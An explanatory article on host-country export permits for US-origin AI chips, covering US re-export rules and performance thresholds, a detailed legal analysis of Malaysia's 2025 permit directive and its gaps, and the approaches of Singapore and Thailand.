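# Export permits for US-origin AI chips in third countries, and how they work with US export controls

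## AI chips, US re-export controls and what a host-country permit adds

An export permit for AI chips in a third country is an authorisation that an exporter must obtain from that country's government before advanced chips leave or pass through its territory. The third country, or host country, is any country other than the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and the destination to which US rules bar their export, usually China. Malaysia has required a host-country permit since 14 July 2025. The permit operates alongside a much older and larger system, the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the EAR and licenses exports of dual-use goods, which are civilian goods with military uses.

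US re-export controls and host-country permits both address diversion, which is the delivery of controlled goods to a user, use or place other than the one authorised or declared. For example, a US supplier may lawfully sell AI chips to a data centre in Southeast Asia, and someone there may later send them to a buyer whom BIS would have refused. That shipment breaks US law, but not necessarily the law of the country it leaves from. The host country can make it illegal there too by requiring an export permit.

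### The chips and how regulators measure them

An AI chip is a processor that does many multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of the arithmetic in training and running an AI model. The most common type is the graphics processing unit (GPU). NVIDIA lists its H100, a widely used GPU, as having 80 gigabytes of memory and drawing up to 700 watts, and it lists servers that hold four or eight of the chips. A server is a computer in a metal case that slides into a rack, which is a cabinet with shared power, cooling and network cables. A data centre is a building full of racks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*, analysts use "hyperscale" only for sites with at least 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet of floor space. In some newer products, such as NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 GPUs, the whole rack is a single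 machine. Controlled chips can therefore reach a border as loose parts, in a server or in a full rack.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted these chips in October 2022 and restated its reasons a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS argues that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems, and that China seeks the chips to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. The latest major BIS rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), adds cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation to the list of dangers. (Following a presidential order, BIS now writes "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", but the chips it refers to are the same.) Chips are also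 easier to control than software because someone has to carry them across a border, while anyone with a network connection can copy software.

A rule about powerful chips needs a number, and BIS uses total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Manufacturers count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2, and 2 × MacTOPS normally matches the "TOPS" or "teraFLOPS" figure on a datasheet. The bit length is the number of bits in the largest input to the multiplication. A chip can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time, so multiplying by the bit length puts both modes on one scale. If a chip has several processing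 units, exporters add up their scores. They use the highest score when different modes give different results.

The H100 shows how this works. NVIDIA advertises 1,979 teraFLOPS (trillion operations per second) for 16-bit arithmetic, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the multiplications by zero. BIS counts only "dense" arithmetic, which doesn't use the shortcut. According to a footnote on NVIDIA's datasheet, the dense figure is half the advertised one, or about 989.5 teraFLOPS. The H100's TPP is therefore 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. The 8-bit mode gives the same score (1,979 dense teraFLOPS × 8). The 64-bit mode, which scientists use for simulations, reaches only 67 teraFLOPS, for a score of 4,288, but the higher score is the one that counts. It is more than three times the main threshold of 4,800. Newer chips are further above the threshold. The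 National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts NVIDIA's B200 at 36,000 and a rack of 72 of them at 2,592,000.

TPP alone would leave an opening for small chips, since a buyer could wire together many modest ones in place of a few large ones. BIS therefore uses a companion measure:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. Only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced manufacturing, count towards the area. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 reaches the upper density threshold of 5.92 if its die area is about 270 square millimetres or less.

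These measures define an entry on the Commerce Control List, the US schedule of goods that can need a licence because of what they are. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). ECCN 3A090 covers the chips, in two groups:

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
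| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming cards, fall outside 3A090 unless their TPP is 4,800 or more. Controlled chips such as the H100 remain controlled inside larger products. ECCN 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Many servers also have encryption functions and so fall under other entries on the list, where BIS added paragraphs ending in ".z" for machines that also meet the performance parameters.

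### How US jurisdiction continues abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* defines which goods are "subject to the EAR". They include everything inside the United States, even goods only passing through from one foreign country to another, and all US-origin goods wherever they are. A server that left California three years ago and has changed hands twice is still subject to the EAR. Whether a particular movement needs a licence depends on the item's classification, destination, end user and end use.

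The EAR distinguish three kinds of movement. An export is a shipment out of the United States. A re-export, as defined in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.14 Reexport*, is a shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer, as defined in *§ 734.16* (reproduced by CustomsMobile), is a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country. For example, a data centre in Johor that sells a server to the company next door makes an in-country transfer, which may need a US licence even though the server never crosses a border. Two other terms describe the route goods take. Goods are in transit when they pass through a country on the way elsewhere without changing vessel or aircraft, and are transhipped when they change vessel or aircraft there.

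Many AI chips never enter the United States. American companies design them, factories in Taiwan make most of them, and assemblers elsewhere build them into servers. BIS reaches these chips through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, an item made abroad is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a "major component" of that plant, is itself such a product. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so one machine that meets this test can bring a foreign factory's chips under US jurisdiction. The version of the rule for advanced computing covers items in 3A090, 4A090 and the ".z" paragraphs bound for anywhere in the world. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) points out that BIS kept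 this worldwide scope when it revised its rules in November 2026. "US origin" and "subject to the EAR" are different categories, so a host government that writes a permit for US-origin chips has to make clear whether it means to include chips fabricated in Taiwan.

Since October 2023 BIS has considered a buyer's ownership as well as the chips' destination, because a Chinese company could otherwise buy chips through a subsidiary in a neighbouring country. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a company if it or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) has its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5. Country Group D:5 is the list of countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China (with Hong Kong), Russia and Iran, and the National Law Review counts 19 others. For example, a data-centre operator in Kuala Lumpur that belongs to a Singapore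 holding company owned by a group in Shenzhen is a restricted-country company, wherever its servers are.

### The US rules from 2022 to 2026

The controls of October 2022 created the two ECCNs and applied them to China. In October 2023 BIS replaced the original technical parameters with TPP and performance density, added an ultimate-parent test, and extended the controls to more countries. From 17 November 2023, shipments to country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 required a licence, except those to some close US partners in those groups. Applications for embargoed countries and Macau faced a presumption of denial, while those for the other destinations faced a presumption of approval unless the buyer was a restricted-country company. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand stayed outside the requirement and, according to the National Law Review, were soon regularly among the top ten importers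 of advanced AI chips. Some of that demand came from data centres that rented computing power to Chinese customers, a practice that looked lawful at the time.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have brought nearly every host country into the licensing system. It created a worldwide licence requirement for the most advanced chips, with lighter treatment for 18 "Tier 1" countries and quantity limits for many others (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance Regarding Advanced*). It also placed the first controls on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Small buyers could each receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply.

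They never had to, because on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement staff not to apply it, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). Chipmakers had argued that the limits would push countries towards Chinese suppliers. The rule had put some EU member states in the second tier, and the European Commission welcomed the decision, as ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported. The controls of 2022 and 2023 remained in force. The text of the abandoned rule also stayed in the regulations, and the edition of Part 734 current in April 2026 still included its provision on model weights. For eighteen months after the announcement, a supplier could ship H100s to Malaysia without a US licence, so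 long as it did not know of a restricted owner, user or use behind the order. Malaysia introduced its permit two months into that period.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that NVIDIA's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100, is eligible if the exporter certifies sufficient supply in the United States and meets conditions on independent testing and customer checks. An H200 shipment to Shanghai can therefore be legal, but only if it is licensed.

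The November 2026 rule, in force since 19 November, formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS stated had never been enforced. The new rule replaced the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights with narrower measures on remote access and a licence requirement for five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia.

### One server and the borders it crosses

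Suppose a company in Texas builds a server with eight H100s, with a combined TPP of about 126,700, and sells it to a data-centre operator in a host country that has no permit rule for chips. The operator has no Chinese owner and the sale is lawful. A year later, the operator sells the server to a local trading firm, which books its shipment to Shenzhen through a port in another country, and nobody applies to BIS for a licence.

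| Stage | Position under US law | Who can hold the crate |
|---|---|---|
| Departure from Texas | Export; needs a licence if the destination, buyer or known use calls for one | US officers, under US law |
| Arrival in the host country | Still subject to the EAR | Host customs, under the host's import law |
| Sale to the trading firm | In-country transfer; may need a licence, depending on the country, the new user and the use | No customs officer, since the server crosses no border |
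| Departure from the host country | Re-export to China; needs a licence | Host customs, if host law gives a ground |
| Change of ship in another port | The same unlicensed re-export | That port's customs, under that country's law |
| Arrival in Shenzhen | The goods have reached a place BIS did not authorise | Chinese customs, under Chinese law |

The middle column shows US jurisdiction in every row. The right-hand column lists US officers only in the first row, when nothing is wrong. If the assembler had built the server in Taiwan, that column would list no US officers, because Taiwanese officers would be at the dock where the server was first shipped. The foreign direct product rule would still apply to the chips.

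The United States has strong remedies after a breach against anyone it can reach, although penalties do not recover the server. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* records that BIS warns of imprisonment, fines and loss of export privileges for breaches of its controls. The United States can also place a foreign company on the Entity List, a register of parties to which suppliers may not send specified US goods without a licence. This is a serious threat to a large data-centre operator that expects to buy every new generation of NVIDIA chips, but it means much less to a trading firm that was set up for a single deal, owns nothing in the United States and will close next month.

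### The argument for a host permit

The weak point in this journey is the departure from the host country. A customs officer there has the authority to open the crate, and the documents may even correctly describe its contents as a computer server bound for China. But customs officers act under their own country's laws, and a breach of the EAR is an offence against US law. Unless the host country has made the same shipment an offence or has another rule that covers it, the officer has no legal ground for stopping it, even if the US government has warned the officer about that crate.

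A host permit supplies that power. The exporter must obtain the permit before the goods move, and exporting without one breaks local law. To prove a breach of US law, an investigator may need to show where the chips were really going, who owned the buyer and what the seller knew, and the evidence may lie in several countries. Under a plain permit requirement, an officer at the dock has to establish only that the goods are on the host's list and that the exporter has no permit for them. If the requirement also covers transit and transhipment, officers have the same power in the port where the goods change ships. The United States cannot consistently object to that extension in principle, since the EAR also apply to foreign goods that merely pass through US territory.

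An exporter may need both a host-country permit and a US licence for one shipment, because neither replaces the other. Part 734 expressly provides that complying with the EAR does not remove duties under foreign law. A host country that wants to allow US-licensed sales, such as an approved H200 order for China, therefore has to ask to see the US licence.

A US licence at the point of first sale does part of the same job as a host-country permit, earlier and without requiring anything of the host. A licensing officer can reject a suspicious buyer and attach conditions to an approval. However, the trading firm in the example was not part of the transaction when the server left Texas, and a condition on the original buyer does not put anyone at the host's port a year later. The November 2026 licence requirement makes the first screening stricter in the five countries but does not change who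 controls whether chips leave them.

The argument assumes that the host is willing and able to enforce its own rule, but it may not be willing. A trading hub makes money by moving containers quickly, a host that courts data centres may not want a reputation for seizing servers, and much of the security benefit goes to the United States. To change these incentives, the Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule lists possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and new licence requirements. Such threats may well lead a host to pass a permit law, but they are less certain to lead it to carry out inspections.

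The ability to enforce a permit rule depends partly on technical knowledge. Officers can't tell a chip's TPP from the outside of a crate, and an eight-GPU server looks much like any other server to someone without training. An exporter who applies for a permit has already identified the goods. A smuggler will declare something else, perhaps used computer parts, and then the rule helps only if an officer opens the box and recognises what is in it. An officer who has learned to look for server racks could still miss a carton of loose H100 GPUs, although each one exceeds the 3A090 threshold by itself.

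## Malaysia's permit for advanced AI chips, step by step

Malaysia introduced its permit on 14 July 2025 without passing a new law. The main text is the *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), issued by the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI), which applies an older power over unlisted goods to AI chips. The Strategic Trade Controller administers the Strategic Trade Act 2010, Malaysia's main export control statute, and the Strategic Trade Secretariat, a unit of MITI, handles the paperwork. MITI also issued a press statement and a guideline for industry. The three documents differ on who has to file, which could determine the outcome of a prosecution.

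### The catch-all power

Malaysia passed the Act after a 2004 UN Security Council resolution asked member states to set up export controls against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, according to MITI's *FAQ* on the Act. The Act's text, in Parliament of Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010), divides goods into two classes. "Strategic items" are goods that the minister has placed on the Strategic Items List by an order in the Gazette, the government's official journal. Section 9 forbids exporting them without a permit, whatever the exporter knows about their use. "Unlisted items" are goods outside the list that could serve a "restricted activity".

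A restricted activity is anything that supports the development, production, handling, use, maintenance, storage or proliferation of weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems. Taking part in transactions with people engaged in such work also counts. The Act's definition of these weapons covers nuclear, chemical and biological ones. It does not cover conventional weapons or surveillance systems, which are among the US government's reasons for restricting AI chips.

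Section 12 is the catch-all control for unlisted items. A person must notify the authorities at least 30 days before exporting an unlisted item if the authorities have told them, or they otherwise know or have reason to believe, that the item will or may serve a restricted activity. The authorities then decide whether the export can go ahead and may require a permit. The section originally covered only exports, but the *Strategic Trade (Amendment) Act 2017* (Parliament of Malaysia, 2017) extended it to transhipment and transit. Transit, as the Act defines it, includes goods that arrive and leave on the same ship without being unloaded, but not goods on a foreign ship that is only passing through Malaysian waters under international law.

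MITI's press statement *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) presented section 12 as a way to close regulatory gaps while the ministry considered adding the chips to the Strategic Items List.

### An annex copied from the US list

The directive's annex gives the chips Malaysian codes that follow US ones. Baker McKenzie noted that the scope of the main code, 3U090, mirrors that of the US entry 3A090.

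| US entry | Malaysian code | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 3U090.a | The most powerful chips, with the same TPP and density thresholds as the US entry |
| 3A090.b | 3U090.b | Less powerful chips, again within the same limits as the US entry |
| 4A090 | 4U090 | Computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain such chips |
| ".z" paragraphs | 3A001.u, 4A003.u, 4A004.u, 4A005.u, 5A002.u, 5A004.u, 5U992 | Goods described in other entries that also meet the thresholds |

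MITI also adopted the US technical notes, including the TPP formula and the exception for weaker chips not meant for data centres. An exporter can therefore start from the manufacturer's US classification, as MITI recommends.

Malaysia's copy of the US threshold does not update automatically. If BIS raised its threshold to release an older generation of chips, those chips would stay in the Malaysian annex until MITI revised it. If BIS lowered the threshold, some chips that needed a US licence would leave Malaysia without coming under the directive.

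### From notice to permit

MITI addressed the directive to intermediary companies and freight forwarders as well as exporters. In an invitation to an October 2025 workshop (MITI, *Announcements*, 2025), the Secretariat warned that the directive created a legal liability for Malaysian freight forwarders. The US State Department's export control assistance programme helped organise the workshop.

MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* sets out three steps. The exporter first compares the product with the annex. If the product meets the specification, or if the exporter cannot tell, the exporter fills in an AI Chips Assessment (AICA) form and emails it to the Secretariat at least 30 days before the goods move. The Secretariat then assesses the form and emails the exporter to say whether a permit is needed.

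On the form, the exporter enters the chip's model, manufacturer, country of origin and quantity, ticks the relevant codes, and states whether it has re-export authorisation from the country of origin. It gives the end user's name and address and states whether the user is a military body and whether anyone has sanctioned or "flagged" it. The exporter also enters the end use, ports, final destination, dates and carrier, and signs a declaration that the information is true. The checklist of attachments includes the US re-export licence "if applicable", the ECCN and the datasheets.

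The form has no field for serial numbers or for the end user's ultimate parent, although whether a shipment needs a US licence can depend on who owns the end user. It also has no direct question about weapons of mass destruction, which is odd because the directive requires this notice only when an exporter suspects the items will be used for such weapons.

If the Secretariat allows the shipment, the exporter applies for a permit through an online system. The directive calls for two attachments, a re-export licence from the "originating" country and the manufacturer's export control classification. MITI's FAQ, which covers permits under the Act generally, adds a technical specification and an end-use statement, a document about who will use the goods and for what. There are four kinds of permit:

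| Permit | What it allows | Longest validity |
|---|---|---|
| Single-use | One shipment to one destination | 6 months |
| Bulk | Several shipments to one country | 2 years |
| Multiple-use | Several shipments to different countries | 2 years |
| Special | One shipment to an end user on Malaysia's restricted list | 1 year |

Bulk and multiple-use permits are open only to companies whose internal compliance programme the Secretariat has approved. Such a programme includes a manager responsible for export controls, screening of every order and record-keeping for at least six years. This approval does not entitle a company to a permit for several shipments of AI chips, because MITI decides case by case.

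The directive also applies in free zones, where companies can store or process goods without the usual customs duties. Malaysian regulations normally exempt strategic items in transit from needing a permit if they go straight into a free commercial zone, stay there and leave the country within 30 days. This exemption does not cover unlisted items under section 12, so H100s in a free zone can need a permit even when many listed goods there do not. MITI also treats shipments to free zones with unclear onward destinations as a warning sign. Its other examples are shell companies, large deals with new or unknown firms, and orders for more chips than a data centre seems to need.

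### The penalties

An individual who intentionally or knowingly breaches the notice requirement faces up to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to RM10 million, or both. A company faces a fine of up to RM20 million. If the breach was neither intentional nor knowing, the maximum penalties are five years in prison and a RM5 million fine for an individual, and a RM10 million fine for a company.

These figures were once minimums. Under the 2010 text, a court had to fine a company at least RM20 million for a knowing breach. Malaysia's Parliament turned the minimums into maximums in the 2017 amendment, to make the law easier on trade, and set no new minimums. The amendment also lets officers settle certain offences out of court for up to half the maximum fine, if the Public Prosecutor consents in writing. If section 12 offences qualify, a company that knowingly shipped a hall full of servers could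 avoid prosecution by paying RM10 million or less. Officers can also seize the goods, and that loss might hurt the company more.

In section 12(4), the lower tier for offences committed "without knowledge" covers people who did not know that the export was unlawful, so not having heard of the directive is no defence. But an exporter has a duty to notify only if the authorities have informed it of a possible weapons use, or if it knows of one or has reason to believe there is one. If none of these applies, the exporter has no duty to notify and so commits no offence in either tier.

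### Surplus servers from Johor

Suppose a data-centre operator in Johor wants to send 16 surplus servers, each with eight H100s, to a sister company's site in Jakarta, and plans to load them on Monday 1 March 2027. The H100 is well above the threshold in 3U090.a, so the servers fall under 4U090. They may also fall under one of the Category 5 codes for encryption, so the operator asks the manufacturer for the classification.

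The operator should also approach BIS early. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, data-centre operators in Indonesia are among those who need a US licence to buy advanced AI chips under the November 2026 rule. The operator should therefore expect a re-export to Jakarta to need a US licence, which the Malaysian permit application has to include.

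The operator must email the AICA form by 30 January. Suppose the Secretariat replies on Friday 12 February that the shipment can proceed with a permit, and the operator applies for a single-use permit the following Monday. MITI aims to decide complete applications within five working days, so the permit could arrive by about 22 February, a week before loading.

That schedule could slip because neither the directive nor the guideline sets a deadline for the Secretariat's first reply, and the operator cannot apply for the permit until it comes. MITI also asks exporters of strategic items, in its FAQ, to apply for a permit at least 30 days before shipment. If the Secretariat applies the same rule to unlisted items, an operator that applies on 15 February cannot ship the servers before 17 March. An operator with a fixed delivery date would do better to start at least two months ahead.

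The application lapses if the operator misses the deadline for supplying any further documents the Secretariat requests. The Secretariat can refuse a permit because the operator gave false information, because the shipment would harm national security, or because a country that regulates the goods has not approved their export, but it must give a reason. It can also suspend or revoke a permit in the national interest. Under section 17, the minister's view of what the national interest requires is final and cannot be challenged in court.

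Customs officers can inspect the crates at the port. Under the 2017 amendment, goods count as exported once they have cleared customs or are loaded on a conveyance that is about to leave, so officers can allege an unlawful export before the ship sails. In practice they may be less strict, because according to MITI's FAQ, customs lets an export go ahead while officials work out whether the goods are strategic items.

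After delivery, the operator must file a verification statement with proof from the Jakarta site that the servers arrived. A January 2026 notice in MITI's *Invitation to STA 2010 Client's Day and STA 2010 Clinic (Southern Region)* (2026) requires permit holders to file the statement within two months of export and keep their records for six years.

The requirements depend on the destination. A transfer to a sister site in Penang would need no notice or permit, because the Act does not treat movements within Malaysia as exports. For a site in Osaka, there might be no US licence to attach, since US law may not require one. The AICA form allows for a missing licence with the words "if applicable", but the directive makes no such allowance.

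All of this assumes that the operator has to file. If the Jakarta site rents its servers to banks and nobody at the operator suspects any link to weapons, the guideline still requires a form, but the directive, read literally, does not.

### The weapons condition

Paragraph 3 of the directive requires notice only from someone who knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that the chips are for a restricted activity. Rahmat Lim & Partners, a Malaysian law firm, concluded in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) that, on a plain reading, an exporter with no such knowledge or suspicion does not have to notify anyone. The firm was unsure whether MITI would insist on notice anyway.

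A trader might sell the 16 servers to an internet company in Shenzhen that wants them to train a shopping assistant. Without a US licence, the sale would break US law, and the permit was supposed to catch such shipments. But a shopping assistant has no apparent link to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, so the trader could argue that there was no duty to notify and therefore no offence. Baker McKenzie raised a similar case when it questioned how far MITI would scrutinise exports to Chinese technology companies for purposes unrelated to these weapons.

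The guideline and the press statement would not help a prosecutor much. Under the guideline, anyone whose product meets the annex must file, but section 12(4) punishes only a breach of section 12(1), and a guideline cannot add to a criminal offence that Parliament has defined. In the press statement, MITI announced that "all exports" of the chips needed a permit, but it described the knowledge condition two lines later.

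The prosecutor has a better argument under the first trigger of section 12(1), which applies when the authorities have informed a person of a possible weapons use, whatever the exporter suspected. In the directive's first paragraph, MITI notifies exporters of controls on AI chips "that may be used in a restricted activity". On this view, everyone in the trade has known since 14 July 2025. w.media's *Malaysia’s chip restrictions still stay despite lifting of ban on sales* similarly argues that traders who skip their checks cannot plead ignorance because MITI has already given notice.

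The trader has two good replies, the first of which rests on the Act's definitions. An unlisted item is defined as one that may be used in a restricted activity, so exporters who hear a general announcement that AI chips may be used in one learn only that the chips are unlisted items. If that were enough to meet the condition in section 12(1), the condition would add almost nothing to the definition. It must therefore require something more specific, such as a warning about a particular buyer or shipment.

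The second reply is that MITI knew how to write an unconditional rule. MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 2/2025* (2025), issued four weeks after the chip directive, covers isocyanates, a group of industrial chemicals with possible nuclear or missile uses. In it the Controller "informs" traders that the chemicals may be used in a restricted activity, and anyone who intends to export them must apply for a permit, whatever they know or suspect. The chip directive instead follows a December 2024 directive on ball bearings, which has the same conditions about knowledge and suspicion. A court could infer that MITI meant the two conditions in the chip directive to limit when a permit is required. The isocyanates directive would weaken the trader's case in one respect, since it shows that MITI thinks a general notice can satisfy section 12(1). MITI rescinded the isocyanates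 directive in May 2026.

The trader has the stronger case on the wording, although a court might give more weight to the directive's evident purpose. The prosecutor's case improves if the buyer has known links to a missile or nuclear programme, because a restricted activity includes transactions with people engaged in such work. It also improves if MITI has written to the exporter about the shipment, since that would satisfy the first trigger even on a narrow reading. The guideline's warning signs are less useful than they look, because a shell company with no website gives a seller reason to suspect diversion, but diversion to an ordinary cloud business is not a weapons use.

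This argument may not apply to some servers. Codes such as 3A001.u and 5A002.u cover goods "described in" entries of the Strategic Items List that also meet the AI thresholds. Goods already covered by the list are strategic items, and section 9 requires a permit for them regardless of what the exporter knows. Baker McKenzie advised exporters to check the list for this reason. If a server's encryption brought it within the listed entry 5A002, a prosecutor could charge the trader under section 9 without mentioning weapons. The maximum penalties are the same. Code 5U992 covers products with mass-market encryption, which fall outside the listed encryption controls, so the gap in section 12 remains for those products.

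Another gap concerns a trader who notifies the Secretariat on time, receives a refusal and ships anyway. Section 12(4) makes it an offence to contravene the notice duty in subsection (1), which this trader has performed. The powers to refuse an export and to require a permit are in subsections (2) and (3). The penalty clause refers to exporting "without a permit", so a court may well read it as covering this case, but the drafting leaves room for a defence that would not exist under section 9.

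### Chips of US origin

The press statement covers chips "of US origin", while the directive has no origin limit, as both Rahmat Lim & Partners and Baker McKenzie observed. A defendant who exported a Chinese-designed accelerator with a TPP above 4,800 might therefore argue that the ministry announced a rule for American chips only. Another who exported H100s might argue that they originate in Taiwan, where they were made.

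Neither argument should defeat an otherwise sound charge, because the duty does not come from the press statement and section 12 applies to goods from anywhere. But a small trader who had read only the press statement might persuade a court that he did not know the export was unlawful, which would halve the maximum penalty.

The paperwork is inconsistent about which country's approval an applicant needs. The directive calls for a re-export licence from the "originating" country, the form has a question about authorisation from the "country of origin", and the FAQ's ground for refusal concerns approval by the "exporting country" from which the goods came to Malaysia. For an H100 made in Taiwan, built into a server elsewhere and sold by a US company, these phrases could refer to different governments. The form's checklist lists the US licence, which is presumably what MITI wants. If an applicant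 supplied a Taiwanese document instead and the Secretariat rejected it based only on the directive's wording, the applicant would have a fair complaint.

### Changes since July 2025

MITI published a revised directive on 8 December 2025. The only substantive change in its notice was that companies with an approved compliance programme could apply for multiple-use and bulk permits from 3 December. The December text is still dated 14 July 2025, and its weapons condition, nine codes and attachments match those in a summary of the July version by the law firm Donovan & Ho. MITI therefore left the weapons condition in place nearly four months after Rahmat Lim & Partners had pointed out its effect.

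Malaysia does not appear to have added the chips to the Strategic Items List. According to MITI's *Strategic Trade Act 2010 and Subsidiary Legislations*, the latest amendment to the list took effect on 2 June 2025, six weeks before the directive. Malaysia still described the chips as "unlisted strategic goods" in a notification to the World Trade Organization (WTO) dated 17 July 2026, recorded in WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026). The Secretariat's announcements up to 9 October 2026 include no listing either.

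Listing the chips would remove the weapons condition, because section 9 would then apply. At present, the minister has to make a Gazette order to add an item. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia* (2025) describes a proposed amendment to the Act that would let MITI add items by a simple notification. The amendment was part of a package that the ministry hoped to bring into force on 1 January 2026. By November 2025, MITI's *Regulatory Updates* (2025) gave the start only as 2026, with the date still to be determined.

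The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports a November 2026 remark by Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, that MITI had introduced additional requirements in "July 2026" for the export, transit and transhipment of high-performance AI chips of US origin. He was almost certainly referring to the July 2025 requirement, and either he or the newspaper got the year wrong. The description closely matches the title of the 2025 press statement, and MITI's announcements from the summer of 2026 contain no new chip rule. Two other reports from the same month also support the earlier date. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* dates the permit requirement to July 2025, and *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) places the controls "last year". The WTO notification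 does date from July 2026, but it records the existing control and adds no requirement for exporters.

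## Other legal bases: control lists, customs offences and general dual-use licensing

Malaysia based its permit on a power over weapons-related goods, so the permit carries that power's weapons condition. Other host countries use different laws. Singapore relies on its strategic-goods statute and on offences of fraud and false declaration. Thailand is extending a general dual-use permit system one category at a time, and Taiwan plans to add AI servers to its control list. In early December 2026, none of the three had a permit requirement aimed at chips above the US performance thresholds.

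### Singapore: strategic goods and false declarations

Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act took effect on 1 January 2003. According to Singapore Customs' *Strategic Goods Control Overview*, it covers export, transit, transhipment, technology transfers and brokering (arranging a deal between other parties). Rajah & Tann's *Strategic Goods Control Legislation Amended to Update Control List* explains that anyone who moves goods on the Strategic Goods Control List out of or through Singapore needs a permit. The Act also has a catch-all for unlisted goods, which Singapore Customs' *Legislation* describes as covering those intended or likely to be used for weapons of mass destruction. Like Malaysia's catch-all, it does not cover chips that a Chinese internet company wants for a shopping assistant.

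In February 2025, Singapore's Second Minister for Trade and Industry, Tan See Leng, told Parliament that the Act follows multilateral regimes, while the US chip rules are unilateral controls that Singapore has no legal obligation to enforce (Ministry of Trade and Industry, *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls*, 2025). The government nevertheless expects companies to take those rules into account where they apply. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong took the same position on 24 November 2026. "We do not enforce America's export controls," he said, adding that Singapore did not want companies to use it as a conduit either (The Straits Times, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*).

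Singapore can still punish dishonesty. In *Export Controls on Advanced Semiconductor and Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technologies* (2025), a circular from Singapore Customs and the trade ministry, the government promised to act against "fraudulent or dishonest practices" that companies use to evade controls they are subject to. The circular encourages know-your-customer checks but does not require them. The trade ministry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* lists possible offences, including false documents, incorrect declarations, and moving or brokering strategic goods without the necessary permit. Prosecutors had already charged three men with fraud in February 2025, in cases reportedly linked to Nvidia chips (WorldECR, 2025).

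Suppose a Singapore trading firm buys eight servers by telling the maker that a local data centre will use them, then ships them to China. Prosecutors can charge the lie as fraud without having to enforce the EAR. They must prove what the firm said, that it was false and that the firm was dishonest at the time. Now suppose the firm told the maker the truth, the maker sold the servers anyway, and the customs declaration gave the correct contents and destination. The shipment still breaks US law, but Singapore law offers little ground for a charge unless the servers fit an entry on the control list or have a weapons use.

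Prosecutors can also struggle to prove that someone lied, because evidence of the real end user is often abroad. In the Megaspeed investigation, Singapore police did not find enough evidence that one former executive had committed declaration offences, and Wong said that the United States had not supplied all the information Singapore requested.

The November 2026 rule has not changed this approach so far. In a joint statement reported in The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*, two Singapore ministries said they were exploring "trusted access" to chips for local companies and would act against anyone who broke Singapore's laws, but they did not announce a chip permit.

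### Thailand: a permit system that has yet to reach computers

Thailand's trade control law of 2019 also concerns goods related to weapons of mass destruction. In November 2025 the committee that oversees the law approved a permit system for dual-use exports, according to The Nation Thailand's *Commerce ministry launches ‘licensing’ scheme to control dual-use exports* (2025). The Commerce Ministry published a new control list on 21 May 2026. Thairath's *Announcement of the List of Goods Related to the National Proliferation* (2026) shows ten categories, numbered 0 to 9, with electronics in category 3 and computers in category 4. However, exporters need a permit for a category only once the ministry has added it to the permit system. The ministry started with category 0, nuclear materials and equipment, on 30 July 2026.

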